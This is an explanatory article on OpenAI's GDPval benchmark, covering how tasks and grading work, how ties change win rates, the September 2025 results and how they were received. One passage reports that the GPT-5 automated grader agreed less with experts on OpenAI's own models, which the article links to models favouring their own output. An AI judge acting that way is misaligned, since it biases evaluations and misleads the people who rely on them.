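# AI models against industry experts on GDPval, 2025 to 2026

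## What GDPval tests and how a win rate is calculated

GDPval, which OpenAI published on September 25, 2025, tests AI models on professional work. A model gets an assignment that a lawyer, a nurse or a film editor might get, along with any files the job needs, and has to produce a finished piece of work (the deliverable), such as a legal brief, a care plan or a spreadsheet. An experienced person from the same occupation then compares it with a human professional's deliverable for the same assignment, without knowing which is which. The model's score is either the percentage of comparisons it wins or the percentage it wins or ties. The name comes from gross domestic product (GDP), because OpenAI took the occupations from the industries that contribute most to US GDP.

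Many earlier tests of language models used exam questions or programming problems. OpenAI's announcement, *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), presented GDPval as a step from these towards the work people do in ordinary jobs. The accompanying paper, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), added an economic reason for the test. Technologies such as electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, so statistics on adoption or growth show a technology's effects late. Testing what models can do provides evidence before most firms have adopted them.

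### The occupations

OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024. Together they make up about three quarters of GDP. The largest are real estate (13.8%) and government (11.3%), and the smallest is information (5.4%), which includes editors, journalists and film producers. Within each sector, OpenAI selected the five predominantly digital occupations with the largest total pay. Retail trade supplied only four, so the total is 44.

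The researchers used O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks of each occupation, to decide what counts as digital. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, label each task as digital or manual. They weighted the tasks by O*NET's ratings of relevance, importance and frequency, and kept occupations in which digital tasks carried at least 60% of the weight. The digital share is 100% for software developers, lawyers and accountants, 81% for registered nurses, and 64% for counter and rental clerks. The last two figures look generous. For the clerks, GPT-4o labelled answering the telephone and advising customers on the care of merchandise as digital. But the threshold only determines which occupations are included. GDPval's tasks are all done on a computer, so its nursing tasks cover documents such as care plans and exclude bedside care.

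Patwardhan and colleagues put the combined annual pay of the 44 occupations at $3 trillion. That figure includes pay for physical work, which GDPval leaves out, so it doesn't measure what the tested tasks are worth. The tasks the researchers published cover 208 of 1,470 O*NET tasks by their count, or about 14%.

### The experts and the tasks

Professionals from each occupation wrote the tasks. OpenAI required at least four years of experience, and the average was 14. Applicants also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. In the version of the paper for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues added that about one in ten applicants got through. They also reported that most of the experts lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, and that pay varied by occupation, starting at $40 an hour. The pay is relevant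 because Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, had worried that writers without much incentive might not bother to make their tasks realistic.

The model receives a written request and, in about two thirds of tasks, one or more reference files. It is not shown the task writer's own deliverable. The writers drew on work from their own careers, and each task went through at least three human reviews (five on average). A generalist checked the task against the project's requirements, someone from the same occupation checked that a colleague could complete it with the material supplied, and another reviewer worked with the writer until it met the standard. OpenAI's models also screened the submissions for problems such as tasks that looked like they would take only five minutes.

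The full set has 1,320 tasks, at least 30 per occupation. OpenAI released the requests and reference files for 220 of them, five per occupation, and calls these the gold subset. The paper's win rates come from this subset.

The conference poster by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2026) shows one task in full. The model is asked to act as a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii. The club sells a secondary membership that lets new or prospective members live on the property before or while they buy or build a home, and the concierge team handles the reservations. The model must produce a standard operating procedure, as a PDF, that shows the team how to enter a reservation. It is given two Word files, one with the steps and one with screenshots. The PDF has to be easy to follow, professionally branded and suitable for both print and screen. Since the files already contain the steps, most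 of the job is to organise, illustrate and lay them out, and a grader will notice a missing screenshot or poor layout about as quickly as a wrong instruction.

Other tasks require the model to find information it isn't given. Brand and Burnham describe one in which an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a quote in Excel. The request includes a price list, but the quote must also meet World Health Organization standards, which the model has to look up. They estimate that more than half of the tasks require research on the live web. About 5% assume a date that has since passed, such as one that asks for an outlook on the energy market in the first half of 2025. These may be easier for later models, which have hindsight.

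The tasks are long by the standards of AI tests. Patwardhan and colleagues report that experts need an average of seven hours per task. Their table for the gold subset gives a higher mean of 9.5 hours, with a median of five hours and a range from half an hour to 100 hours. The experts estimated the times themselves, and reviewers from the same occupation checked the estimates.

The tasks are also more clearly defined than most office work. The model gets one request with all the context and submits its work once, without asking a client questions or revising after feedback. OpenAI left out tasks that depend on extensive unwritten knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication between people. Experts rated 89% of the requests in the gold subset as well specified. To test how much this matters, the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, dropping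 details such as where in the files to find a number, and had GPT-5 try again. It did worse, and struggled in particular to work out the missing context. So a GDPval score mostly measures how well a model does a job that somebody has already defined.

### From two deliverables to a verdict

The grader is a professional from the task's occupation, who reads the request and reference files, ranks the unlabelled deliverables by how well they fulfil the request, and justifies the ranking in writing. Each comparison takes more than an hour on average. The grader rates the model's deliverable as better than the expert's, as good as it, or worse. Graders consider correctness and often also structure, style, formatting and relevance. OpenAI had the task writers draw up scoring rubrics to make the grading more consistent. But Brand and Burnham point out that outsiders know little about how the comparisons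 work in practice, particularly what OpenAI does to make graders judge as a paying customer would and not on surface qualities.

The blinding is imperfect. The researchers removed model names from the file names but left style and content alone, and they concede that graders may have guessed where a deliverable came from. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Anthropic's Claude tended to write in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Graders who recognized AI work might have marked it down or up depending on their opinion of AI, but nobody has measured the overall effect on scores.

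In each comparison, the human answer comes from the expert who wrote the task, and every model is compared with that same answer. If it is weak, all the models benefit. The expert may also have an advantage because they wrote the task with a particular result in mind. Patwardhan and colleagues report no comparisons between two experts' deliverables for the same task, which would have shown how often a second professional beats or ties the first.

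For the first results, OpenAI had each model attempt every task three times, and three graders judged each attempt. That makes nine comparisons per task and, over the gold subset, 3 × 3 × 220 = 1,980 comparisons per model. The nine comparisons on a task are not independent, because they share one request and one human deliverable. The 95% margin of error around a score of 50% would be about 2 percentage points either way if all 1,980 comparisons were independent, and between 6 and 7 points if the nine verdicts on each task always agreed, which would reduce the effective sample to 220. The real margin lies between these, so a gap of a point or two between models means little. Scores for single occupations are less precise, since each rests on only five tasks. The figure of 1,980 applies only to the first results. Brand and Burnham found no statement of how many graders judged the models that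 OpenAI evaluated later.

### How often graders agree

Experts who look at the same pair of deliverables often disagree. To measure this, Patwardhan and colleagues turn each verdict into a number H, which is 1 if the grader prefers the model's deliverable, 0 if the grader prefers the expert's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders is then

1 − |H₁ − H₂|

averaged over pairs of graders and over deliverables. Identical verdicts count as 1, opposite verdicts as 0, and a tie against a win or a loss as one half. The result was 70.8%. The usual summary, that experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, is thus slightly loose, since part of the 71% can come from half-agreements.

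Some of the experts' 71% agreement would arise by chance. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5 in *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) imply that it won 35.5% of comparisons, tied 3.3% and lost 61.2%. Two graders who gave verdicts at random in these proportions would score about 53% on the same formula. By that rough measure, the experts got less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Experts also disagreed in a follow-up. The researchers showed new experts a sample of the deliverables with which GPT-5 had lost, and in 23% of the ratings these experts preferred GPT-5's work.

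The overall scores still have some meaning, even though a single verdict is unreliable. Over many comparisons, random errors fairly predictably pull a model's score towards the middle, making a weak model look somewhat better than it is and a strong one somewhat worse. But averaging can't remove a preference that most graders share, such as one for an attractive layout.

Human grading is slow and expensive, so OpenAI also built an automated grader, a version of GPT-5 that reads the request, the reference files, both deliverables and a rubric, and predicts which one an expert would prefer. Its agreement with human experts, on the same formula, was 65.7%, about five points below the agreement between humans. The average hides a problem. The grader agreed less well with experts on deliverables from OpenAI's own stronger models, and Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with evidence that models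 tend to favour their own output. It also has no internet access and can run only Python code, and the researchers marked 12 of the 220 tasks as ones it could not grade reliably. OpenAI offers the tool to outside researchers but does not treat it as a replacement for experts. (The firm Artificial Analysis, which runs its own version of the test under the name GDPval-AA, has a model do the judging throughout.)

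### Three ways to treat a tie

Let w, t and l be the shares of comparisons that a model wins, ties and loses, so that w + t + l = 1. OpenAI has published three different percentages based on such verdicts:

- Wins or ties, w + t, is the usual headline figure. It gives the share of comparisons in which the model's deliverable was at least as good as the expert's.
- Clear wins, w, leaves the ties out of the count of successes but keeps them in the total.
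- The no-ties rate gives the model's share when ties are not allowed.

In December 2025, OpenAI published a no-ties rate alongside the rates for clear wins and for wins or ties, but did not define it. The name suggests that graders had to pick a side, and clear wins plus half the ties (w + t/2) is a good approximation of the rate. GPT-5.2 Thinking had 70.9% wins or ties and 49.8% clear wins, which leaves 21.1% ties. The formula gives about 60.4%, against a published no-ties rate of 61.0%. Dropping the ties and dividing wins by wins plus losses would give 63.1%, which is further off. For the other two models with all three figures, the formula comes within 0.6 points of the published rate.

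"Win rate" can mean clear wins alone or wins plus ties. In their cost analysis, Patwardhan and colleagues define it as the share of comparisons in which the model's deliverable is better, which would exclude ties. But their 39.0% for GPT-5 is close to the 38.8% that OpenAI later gave for wins plus ties, not to the 35.5% for clear wins. Epoch AI's page of GDPval scores shows a win-rate measure by default and offers wins plus ties where the data include it.

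The choice of measure changes where parity lies, meaning the score of a model whose work graders prefer exactly as often as they prefer the expert's. Suppose that two equally good producers tie in a share t of comparisons. They split the rest evenly, so each wins (1 − t)/2. On wins or ties, each therefore scores

(1 − t)/2 + t = (1 + t)/2.

When a model and the experts win equally often, the model's wins-or-ties score is 50% with no ties and 60.5% with 21% ties. Both sides get full credit for each tie, so their wins-or-ties scores add up to more than 100% when there are ties. Counting only clear wins, parity is (1 − t)/2, where t is the share of ties, or 39.5% with 21% ties. If ties are excluded from the total, parity is always 50%.

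A small example shows all three at work. A model goes through ten comparisons, wins five, ties two and loses three.

| Measure | Calculation | Model's score | Parity with two ties in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins or ties | (5 + 2) / 10 | 70% | 60% |
| Clear wins | 5 / 10 | 50% | 40% |
| No-ties rate, ties split evenly | (5 + 1) / 10 | 60% | 50% |

The scores differ by up to 20 points, but the model is 10 points above parity on each measure. With ties split evenly, the distance from parity is always half the difference between wins and losses, (w − l)/2, so a model is above parity whenever it wins more often than it loses.

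The formula uses the share of ties from comparisons between a model and an expert. Two equally skilled professionals might tie more or less often, but only comparisons between experts could show whether they do.

There is still a case for using wins or ties as the headline figure. Brand and Burnham regard it as the most informative one, because on some tasks the expert's deliverable may leave so little room for improvement that even an excellent model could only tie. It is also practical, because it measures how often the model's work is at least as good as a professional's. But it doesn't show which of the two is better, and the conference poster is misleading because it draws the parity line at 50% on wins plus ties. That is nearly right for GPT-5, which has about 3% ties and for which parity lies at 51.7%. With 21% ties, the line is more than ten points too low. At that tie rate, a model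 that scored 55% on wins or ties would have won 34% of its comparisons and lost 45%.

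## September 2025: the first results, from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.1

OpenAI tested seven models for the launch of GDPval, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best. Graders rated its work as better than or as good as the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. GPT-5, OpenAI's newest model at the time, came second with 38.8%, and GPT-4o, the oldest of the seven, came last with 12.4%. The other four were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok 4, and OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o4-mini, both released in April 2025.

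| Model | Company | Wins or ties | How OpenAI ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 47.6% | Claude app |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | OpenAI | 38.8% | Web search and code tools |
| o3 (high effort) | OpenAI | 34.1% | Web search and code tools |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | about 29% | Web search and code tools |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | between GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Gemini app |
| Grok 4 | xAI | between GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Grok app |
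| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 12.4% | Web search and code tools |

The scores for Claude, GPT-5, o3 and GPT-4o come from OpenAI's headline chart, which TechRadar reproduced in *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks*. Gemini and Grok also scored well above GPT-4o on that chart. The o4-mini score comes from Patwardhan and colleagues' table of the win rates behind their cost analysis. The table's figures for GPT-5 (39.0%), o3 (35.2%) and GPT-4o (12.5%) differ slightly from the chart's, and the researchers don't explain why. The largest difference is 1.1 points, which is within the margin of error.

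Claude was close to parity but probably short of it. If it tied as rarely as GPT-5 did, parity would be at 51.7%, four points above its score. The margin of error on a single score is between 2 and 7 points, so Claude's work may already have been as good as the experts' on this set of tasks. Its lead over GPT-5 is more certain because the gap is larger, at 8.8 points, and both models did the same 220 tasks against the same human deliverables, so an unusually easy or hard set of tasks would have affected both.

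### Conflicting figures

Some news reports gave higher scores. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*, a reprint of TechCrunch's launch-day article, gives 49% for Claude, 40.6% for GPT-5 and 13.7% for GPT-4o. These scores also count wins and ties, and each is between 1.3 and 1.8 points higher than in the chart. The article describes the score as an average over the 44 occupations. That can't explain the difference, because every occupation has five tasks in the gold subset, so averaging over occupations gives the same result as averaging over tasks.

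The most likely explanation is that reporters received numbers from an earlier round, since all three figures are too high by a similar amount. The researchers used an earlier version of the gold subset for at least one experiment, and they note that its win rates don't match those in the main results. The figures to use are 47.6% and 38.8%, because the first is in every version of the paper and OpenAI repeated the second in December 2025, when it compared GPT-5 with a newer model.

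In the first version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues reported Claude's 47.6% and then mistakenly wrote that model deliverables matched or beat the experts' in "just over half the tasks". They kept the phrase in an October revision. But OpenAI wrote "just under half" in its announcement, published on the same day as the first version, and the conference version of the paper now has the same wording. A model could win most of its comparisons on more than half of the tasks and still score 47.6% overall, but the paper doesn't report a count of such tasks, and the researchers changed the phrase without changing the number.

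### A linear trend on three dates

In its announcement, OpenAI described the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 as "a clear linear trend". But in the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues called it roughly linear, and they kept that phrase in the abstract of the conference version.

The trend rests on at most four models and, because o3 and o4-mini came out on the same day, only three dates: May 2024, April 2025 and August 2025. A straight line fits any two points perfectly, so the April models are the only test of whether progress was linear. The line from GPT-4o to GPT-5 rises by about 1.8 points a month and passes through 32% in April 2025, close to the scores of o3 (34.1%) and o4-mini (about 29%). But many curves would fit the results from three dates as well as a straight line does.

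The best OpenAI model's score rose by about 2 points a month between GPT-4o and o3, and by 1.3 points a month between o3 and GPT-5, but this isn't good evidence of a slowdown. Even if all the comparisons were independent, which they aren't, the second rate could be anywhere from 0.4 to 2.1 points a month.

GPT-4o answers directly, while o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 work through a problem at length before answering. Some of the 22-point rise from GPT-4o to o3 presumably comes from that change, which OpenAI could make only once. Tejal Patwardhan, who leads evaluations at OpenAI, nevertheless told TechCrunch that she expected the trend to continue. Scores did keep rising, but much faster than before. Extending the line past GPT-5 gives about 46% for December 2025, the month in which OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

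The announcement is also inconsistent about the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5, saying in one place that performance more than doubled and in another that it more than tripled. The rise from 12.4% to 38.8% is a factor of 3.1. That factor is high mainly because GPT-4o started so low, so the gain of 26.4 percentage points is more informative.

### Why Claude came first

Patwardhan and colleagues say Claude's main strength was aesthetics, such as document formatting and slide layout. According to BusinessGhana, OpenAI said it believed Claude scored so high because it tended to make pleasing graphics, "rather than sheer performance". OpenAI had an obvious interest in explaining a rival's score this way, but the paper's breakdown by file type gives the explanation some support.

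The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) gives win rates by file type, read off the chart. GPT-5 led Claude on plain text by 22% to 14%. Claude led on Excel files by 45% to 36%, and on the mixed category of other formats by 50% to 49%. Claude also reached 46% on PDFs and 48% on PowerPoint files, and Patwardhan and colleagues confirm that it had the best results on every type except plain text. If the chart uses the same measure as the headline score, most of Claude's lead must have come from PDFs, spreadsheets and slide decks, because it was only one point ahead on the other formats and eight points behind on text.

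The Decoder suggests that layout and visual design influenced the graders. Neat formatting can raise a model's score even when its content is no better, but not on plain text. This is a good explanation of why Claude beat GPT-5, but a less convincing one of why both models did so badly on plain text. The expert's PDF has a layout too, so good formatting only helps a model that designs better than the expert. Patwardhan and colleagues also caution that the text tasks tend to come from different occupations and involve different kinds of work. Experts may be harder to beat on those tasks.

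Whether appearance should be judged separately from performance is also debatable. Someone who asks for a slide deck to show clients wants it to look professional, and several of the published requests explicitly include this requirement. The worry is that formatting may hide weak content in some deliverables. Measuring how often this happened would require grading the same content with and without the formatting, and OpenAI didn't publish such a test.

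### What the graders wrote

The graders' written justifications give some direct evidence on why models lost. The researchers read through them and saw that most complaints were about instructions, facts or formatting. They then had a model sort all the justifications into these categories and into narrower types. Each comparison could get only one label, and it got none if the reason was unclear. The conference version of the paper gives the results as percentages of all comparisons:

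| Reason | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | 2.68% | 2.22% | 3.43% | 3.18% |
| Requested deliverable missing | 1.77% | 1.36% | 7.78% | 6.01% |
| Required content missing | 3.79% | 5.40% | 8.23% | 8.23% |
| Required visuals missing | 2.42% | 2.47% | 3.23% | 3.43% |
| Wrong format | 0.56% | 0.81% | 4.19% | 4.90% |
| Unusable files | 0.96% | 0.81% | 1.36% | 0.86% |
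| Broken formatting | 2.58% | 5.05% | 4.65% | 8.18% |
| All labelled reasons | 14.76% | 18.12% | 32.87% | 34.79% |

Gemini and Grok had by far the most trouble following instructions. They often omitted promised files, ignored the reference data, or used the wrong format. Factual errors were a minor problem for all four models by this count, but graders may have missed some, since a wrong number deep in a spreadsheet is much harder to spot than a missing file.

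The largest difference between Claude and GPT-5 is in broken formatting, where Claude did better by 2.5 points, which fits the usual explanation of its lead. The next largest is in missing content, where Claude did better by 1.6 points. These results are hard to reconcile with the researchers' description of GPT-5 as excelling at following instructions. Their examples are that it produced the requested format and included all the requested sections, but by their own count Claude was slightly ahead on both. The four types of instruction failure add up to 8.5% for Claude and 10.0% for GPT-5. GPT-5 did make slightly fewer factual errors, in 44 of 1,980 comparisons against 53 for Claude.

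The description of GPT-5 also changed between versions of the paper. Patwardhan and colleagues first credited it with accuracy, which included both following instructions carefully and calculating correctly. They wrote that it lost mainly because of formatting errors, while Claude, Gemini and Grok lost mostly because they didn't follow instructions. In the conference version, which is also the first to include the table, they credit GPT-5 only with following instructions and describe Claude as good at it too. On their conference poster, they still describe GPT-5 as stronger on accuracy and calculations, and as losing mainly because of formatting. The table supports the more modest conclusion that Claude and GPT-5 followed instructions about equally well, and much better than Gemini and Grok did.

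Most of the losses also have no label, because the grader's reason was unclear or didn't fit the categories. GPT-5 lost 61% of its comparisons, but only 18% have a label. Claude lost 52%, and fewer than 15% have one. The labelled faults account for 3.4 points of the 8.8-point gap between the two models, so graders may have had other reasons for preferring Claude's work.

### Apps against tools

OpenAI ran Claude, Gemini and Grok through their makers' own apps, but ran its own models through its programming interface (API), with web search, a tool for running code and several extra software libraries. The first version of the paper mentioned the use of makers' apps only for Claude, and the conference version added Gemini and Grok.

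The researchers tested Claude through its app because they wanted every model to do as well as it could. Anthropic had just given the app better features for creating and analysing files, and it handled files more reliably than Anthropic's API. The APIs for Gemini and Grok had similar limitations. The paper's cost figures cover only OpenAI's models because the Claude app doesn't report how long the model ran or how much text it processed.

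The scores compare models together with the tools around them. Claude's app was a finished product that could already produce office documents, while GPT-5 worked in a setup that OpenAI's researchers had built and soon found ways to improve. Some of Claude's lead may therefore be due to the app. Likewise, at the bottom of the ranking, the app and not the model may have been at fault when Gemini or Grok failed to supply a promised file. Running all seven models with identical tools would have separated the effect of the model from that of the app, but it would have handicapped the models whose APIs couldn't handle the files.

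### What raised the scores

The researchers ran o3 and GPT-5 at low, medium and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much computation a model uses before it answers. Higher effort raised o3's score by up to 4.3 points and GPT-5's by up to 6.1.

These effects are large compared with the differences between models. At high effort, GPT-5 was 4.7 points ahead of o3. If the 6.1 points are the difference between low and high effort, GPT-5 at low effort would have scored about 33%, slightly below o3 at high effort. A GDPval score therefore applies to a model at a particular effort setting. The headline figures for OpenAI's reasoning models show them at their best, and GPT-5 would have produced weaker work at a lower setting.

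A second experiment dealt with GPT-5's formatting errors, many of which were obvious to anyone who opened the file. More than half of its PDFs contained black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had what the researchers call egregious formatting errors. GPT-5 can process images, so it could have noticed these errors by looking at its files, but it did so in only 15% of cases.

The researchers wrote a long set of general instructions that told it to check. The model had to avoid unusual characters that display badly on some computers, such as a special kind of hyphen, and keep its text short. Before submitting, it had to go through five steps:

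1. Convert every visual deliverable into images, one for each page or slide.
2. Look at the images for text or graphics that overlap, run off the page or are hard to read.
3. Write small programs to check for blank pages and similar faults.
4. Match each instruction in the request to the part of the deliverable that fulfils it.
5. Open the final files to make sure that they work and that nothing is missing or superfluous.

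If the model found a problem, it had to fix it and start again from the first step. The instructions had much of their text in capitals and included a warning that skipping the conversion to images would mean failing the task.

GPT-5 then inspected its work in 97% of cases. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with serious errors fell from 86% to 64%, and its win rate against the experts rose by 5 points. Since most of the files still had serious errors after these inspections, GPT-5 evidently often failed to detect the errors or couldn't fix them.

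The instructions alone may not have produced the 5 points. The researchers also improved the scaffolding, meaning the tools and control program around the model. They let GPT-5 fetch material from the web while it worked, and had it produce four versions of each deliverable, from which another copy of GPT-5 chose the best. The paper attributes the gain to prompting in the text but to prompting and scaffolding together in the chart's caption, and doesn't give separate figures. Choosing among four versions could well have contributed, since it gives the model several chances to avoid a bad result.

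Adding 5 points to GPT-5's headline score would bring it to about 44%, closing more than half the gap with Claude. This is probably the best evidence that much of Claude's lead came from presentation and tools. It doesn't show that GPT-5 would have caught up under equal conditions, because Claude didn't get the same instructions or four attempts. Claude probably would have gained something too, though perhaps less, because it had fewer formatting errors to fix.

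OpenAI also trained an internal, experimental version of GPT-5 further to see whether its GDPval score would improve. It reported that the score did improve, but gave no figure and didn't describe the training. The announcement mentions larger models and richer task context as other sources of improvement. The training result is relevant to all of OpenAI's later scores, because the company knew from the start that it could train for this kind of task. Such training might make a model better at office work in general, or mostly better at producing the sort of deliverable that GDPval's graders like, and a higher GDPval score alone can't show which happened.

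### Where the models did worse

According to TechRadar's reading of the charts, Claude led in eight of the nine sectors. The strongest models came close to parity with the experts in government, retail trade and wholesale trade, while every model scored low in some other sectors. Scores varied similarly across occupations, but each occupation's score is based on only five tasks, so the sector scores are more reliable.

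Win rates were also highest on tasks that take an expert less than two hours, and they fell steadily as tasks got longer. GDPval counts every task equally, so a half-hour task affects the score as much as one that takes two weeks. In the gold subset, a quarter of the tasks take about 2.4 hours or less, and another quarter take ten hours or more. Based on the published averages, the longest quarter must account for more than half of the set's working hours. If OpenAI weighted tasks by expert time, every model with this pattern would score lower. Claude's 47.6% is therefore not the share of the work, measured in hours, that it could do as well as an expert.

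GPT-5's lower score on the shortened requests suggests another weakness. The researchers had removed details of where to find data, as well as advice on how to approach the task and format the result. This experiment used the earlier version of the gold subset, so its win rates can't be compared with the 38.8%.

The researchers interpret the drop as a sign that GPT-5 handled unclear assignments badly. That may be right, but the comparison had also become less fair. The human deliverable came from the person who wrote the original task and knew all the details, including the preferred format, while GPT-5 had to guess them. An expert given only the short version might also have done worse. To compare how well GPT-5 and professionals resolve ambiguity, the researchers would have needed new human deliverables based on the short requests. Even so, the result is a warning about everyday use, where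 people seldom describe a task as fully as GDPval's original prompts did.

Experts took a second look at a sample of GPT-5's losses and judged how serious the failures were. They preferred GPT-5's work in 23% of the ratings, and considered it acceptable but weaker than the human work in roughly half, bad in about 26%, and catastrophic (a wrong diagnosis, for example) in about 3%.

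## Autumn 2025: how the first results were received

In September 2025, experts still beat every model on GDPval overall, but some headlines suggested the opposite. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) appeared on the day of the launch. Victor Tangermann's *OpenAI Releases List of Work Tasks It Says ChatGPT Can Already Replace*, on the technology site Futurism, gave examples such as assessing images of skin lesions and designing a property brochure. These were tasks in the test. OpenAI had not published a list of replaceable tasks, and GPT-5, its best model, had lost 61% of its comparisons.

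The newsletter Smol AI made the strongest claim, that Claude Opus 4.1 was "within 95% of AGI" (artificial general intelligence), apparently by dividing Claude's score of 47.6% by 50%. It also said Claude outperformed the experts in most categories, probably confusing this with Claude's lead over the other models in eight of the nine sectors. But OpenAI had itself linked the test to AGI. Tejal Patwardhan told Axios that measuring real-world performance was a key way to track progress towards AGI.

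OpenAI was much more cautious about jobs. It wrote in its announcement that most jobs are "more than just a collection of tasks", and that models could handle routine work and leave people more time for work that needs creativity and judgement. Ronnie Chatterji, its chief economist, told Axios that the economic value came from AI "as a complement to workers". He expected the mix of tasks in a job to change, and thought the effect on the job market would be hard to track. Tangermann attributed the careful language to public relations, since a company that celebrated job losses would look bad.

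OpenAI's word "routine" doesn't fit the GDPval tasks very well. Patwardhan and colleagues list the tasks' difficulty as an advantage of GDPval in their paper. Writing a legal brief or editing a film is the kind of work that OpenAI, in its announcement, would leave to people. However, the models won most often on short tasks, which partly supports OpenAI's description.

Some business readers weren't interested in the reassurance that AI would not replace workers. Constellation Research's *Why CxOs, enterprises need to follow OpenAI's GDPval LLM benchmark* noted that vendors keep describing AI as collaborative, then recommended GDPval to executives who were considering AI as a replacement for labour.

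### Forecasts

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, whose model had come first, was among the most enthusiastic readers. In issue 429 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, Clark (2025) suggested that GDPval might become for the whole economy what SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, had been for programming. He argued that AI companies now test their models on realistic work from 44 occupations, and that the models already come close to people. He predicted that they would soon be better than many people at these tasks, and that then "extremely strange things will happen to the economy".

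Doing well on GDPval's tasks is weak evidence that a model could fill the jobs, because the benchmark covers only a small part of each occupation's tasks and none that depend on communication between people. Elsewhere in the same issue, Clark wrote that the size of AI's economic effects depends on how capable the models become and how quickly they spread, particularly in regulated industries and physical work, and that nobody yet knew either. He expected fast growth in a fairly normal economy if a dollar spent on AI brings in five dollars of revenue, but expected the whole system to be upended if it brings in a hundred. GDPval provides evidence about capability but almost none about the speed of adoption.

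Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, responded a week after the launch in *Real AI Agents and Real Work*. He wrote that the experts had won "but barely", and that the next generation of models should beat them on average if the pattern held. "Barely" is accurate for Claude but not for the other models. His forecast came true in less than three months.

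Geoff Colvin, a senior editor at Fortune, told business leaders to get to know the GDPval paper. In *OpenAI study suggests AI may be about to eclipse human expertise*, Colvin (2025) pointed out that the share of OpenAI's outputs that matched or beat the experts' had more than tripled. If improvement continued at that rate, which he called "a big if", OpenAI's models would be better than people at these tasks within a few months.

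Whether that follows depends on what "that rate" means. GPT-5 scored 38.8%, and parity at its share of ties would be about 51.7%. If scores kept growing by the same factor as between GPT-4o and GPT-5, an OpenAI model would reach parity about four months after GPT-5, in December 2025. If they kept growing by the same number of points, it would take seven months. Growth by a constant factor gives the right month for parity, but it can't continue for long, because the score would pass 100% about a year after GPT-5.

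Axios reported an even stronger trend, quoting OpenAI's report as finding that improvement was "super-linear", meaning that the gains were getting larger. Neither the announcement nor the paper reports more than a linear trend, so Axios may have seen a draft. Tangermann probably had early material too, since he gave the same 13.7% for GPT-4o as TechCrunch.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *GDPval models could automate the U.S. economy by 2027*, used a better kind of curve. It plots the scores on a logit scale, which replaces a score p by

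ln(p / (1 − p)),

the logarithm of the odds. A straight line on this scale flattens as the score approaches 100% and never passes it. For example, a line from GPT-4o's 12.4% in May 2024 to Claude's 47.6% in August 2025 reaches 90% in early 2027. The post acknowledges that its own fit has only three data points, so many other curves would have done as well.

Its title has a bigger problem than the small sample. A score of 90% would mean that, on computer tasks somebody had already defined, a model's work was at least as good as an expert's in nine out of ten comparisons. Much of the US economy consists of other work, and even in the 44 occupations, somebody has to decide what needs doing and take responsibility for the result.

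### Tasks, jobs and careers

Mollick said that AI was not ready to replace jobs, at least not soon, because OpenAI had measured individual tasks rather than whole jobs. His own job includes teaching, research, administration and supporting students, and an AI that takes over one of these changes how he spends his time without replacing him.

Mollick also thought a single task could matter a great deal. He gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model than the one in OpenAI's test, an economics paper with its data and asked it to reproduce the findings. Claude translated the statistical code from one programming language to another, worked through the results and reported success. Mollick checked some of them himself and had GPT-5 Pro check the work again. Researchers seldom reproduce papers because doing it by hand takes many hours, so a faster way could help a whole field find its errors. But Mollick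 also had Claude turn one corporate memo into 17 different slide decks, which nobody needed. GDPval doesn't measure that kind of waste, because its tasks are all work that someone is presumed to want.

Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* accepted the distinction between tasks and jobs but did not find it reassuring. New employees learn by doing routine tasks. Junior lawyers spend years drafting memos before they argue important cases, and young scientists develop a feel for experiments by doing dull lab work. If models can do most of the tasks that OpenAI said can be written down, many companies will stop hiring beginners, and nobody will acquire the judgement that OpenAI expected people to contribute.

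This argument is plausible, but it depends on how employers behave, which GDPval doesn't measure. A firm that will need senior staff in ten years has a reason to keep training juniors, although it may hope that its competitors will do the training. GDPval may even understate the threat that models' capabilities pose to beginners, because it compares models' work with that of people who have 14 years of experience on average. A model that nearly matches them would presumably do better against someone in their first year.

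*AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, a position paper from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, argues for "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI solve a task together. Benchmarks influence what researchers work on, so testing AI alone encourages them to build replacements for people, while joint tests would reward systems that are helpful and easy to understand. The argument applies to GDPval because OpenAI called its models a complement to workers but tested them as substitutes. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how much time experts could save with a model's help, but they calculated this from separate measurements of the models and the experts, and did not watch anyone do a task with a model.

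Evidence from workplaces was less encouraging than the scores. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can Already Do Some Work Tasks* cited an MIT Media Lab study reporting that 95% of organizations were getting no return on their AI spending. It also cited researchers at BetterUp Labs and Stanford who blamed "workslop", AI-generated material that looks like good work but has too little substance to be useful. These findings are compatible with GDPval, because a model can produce a good report from a complete request and still earn a company nothing, for instance if requests are usually incomplete or checking the reports takes too long.

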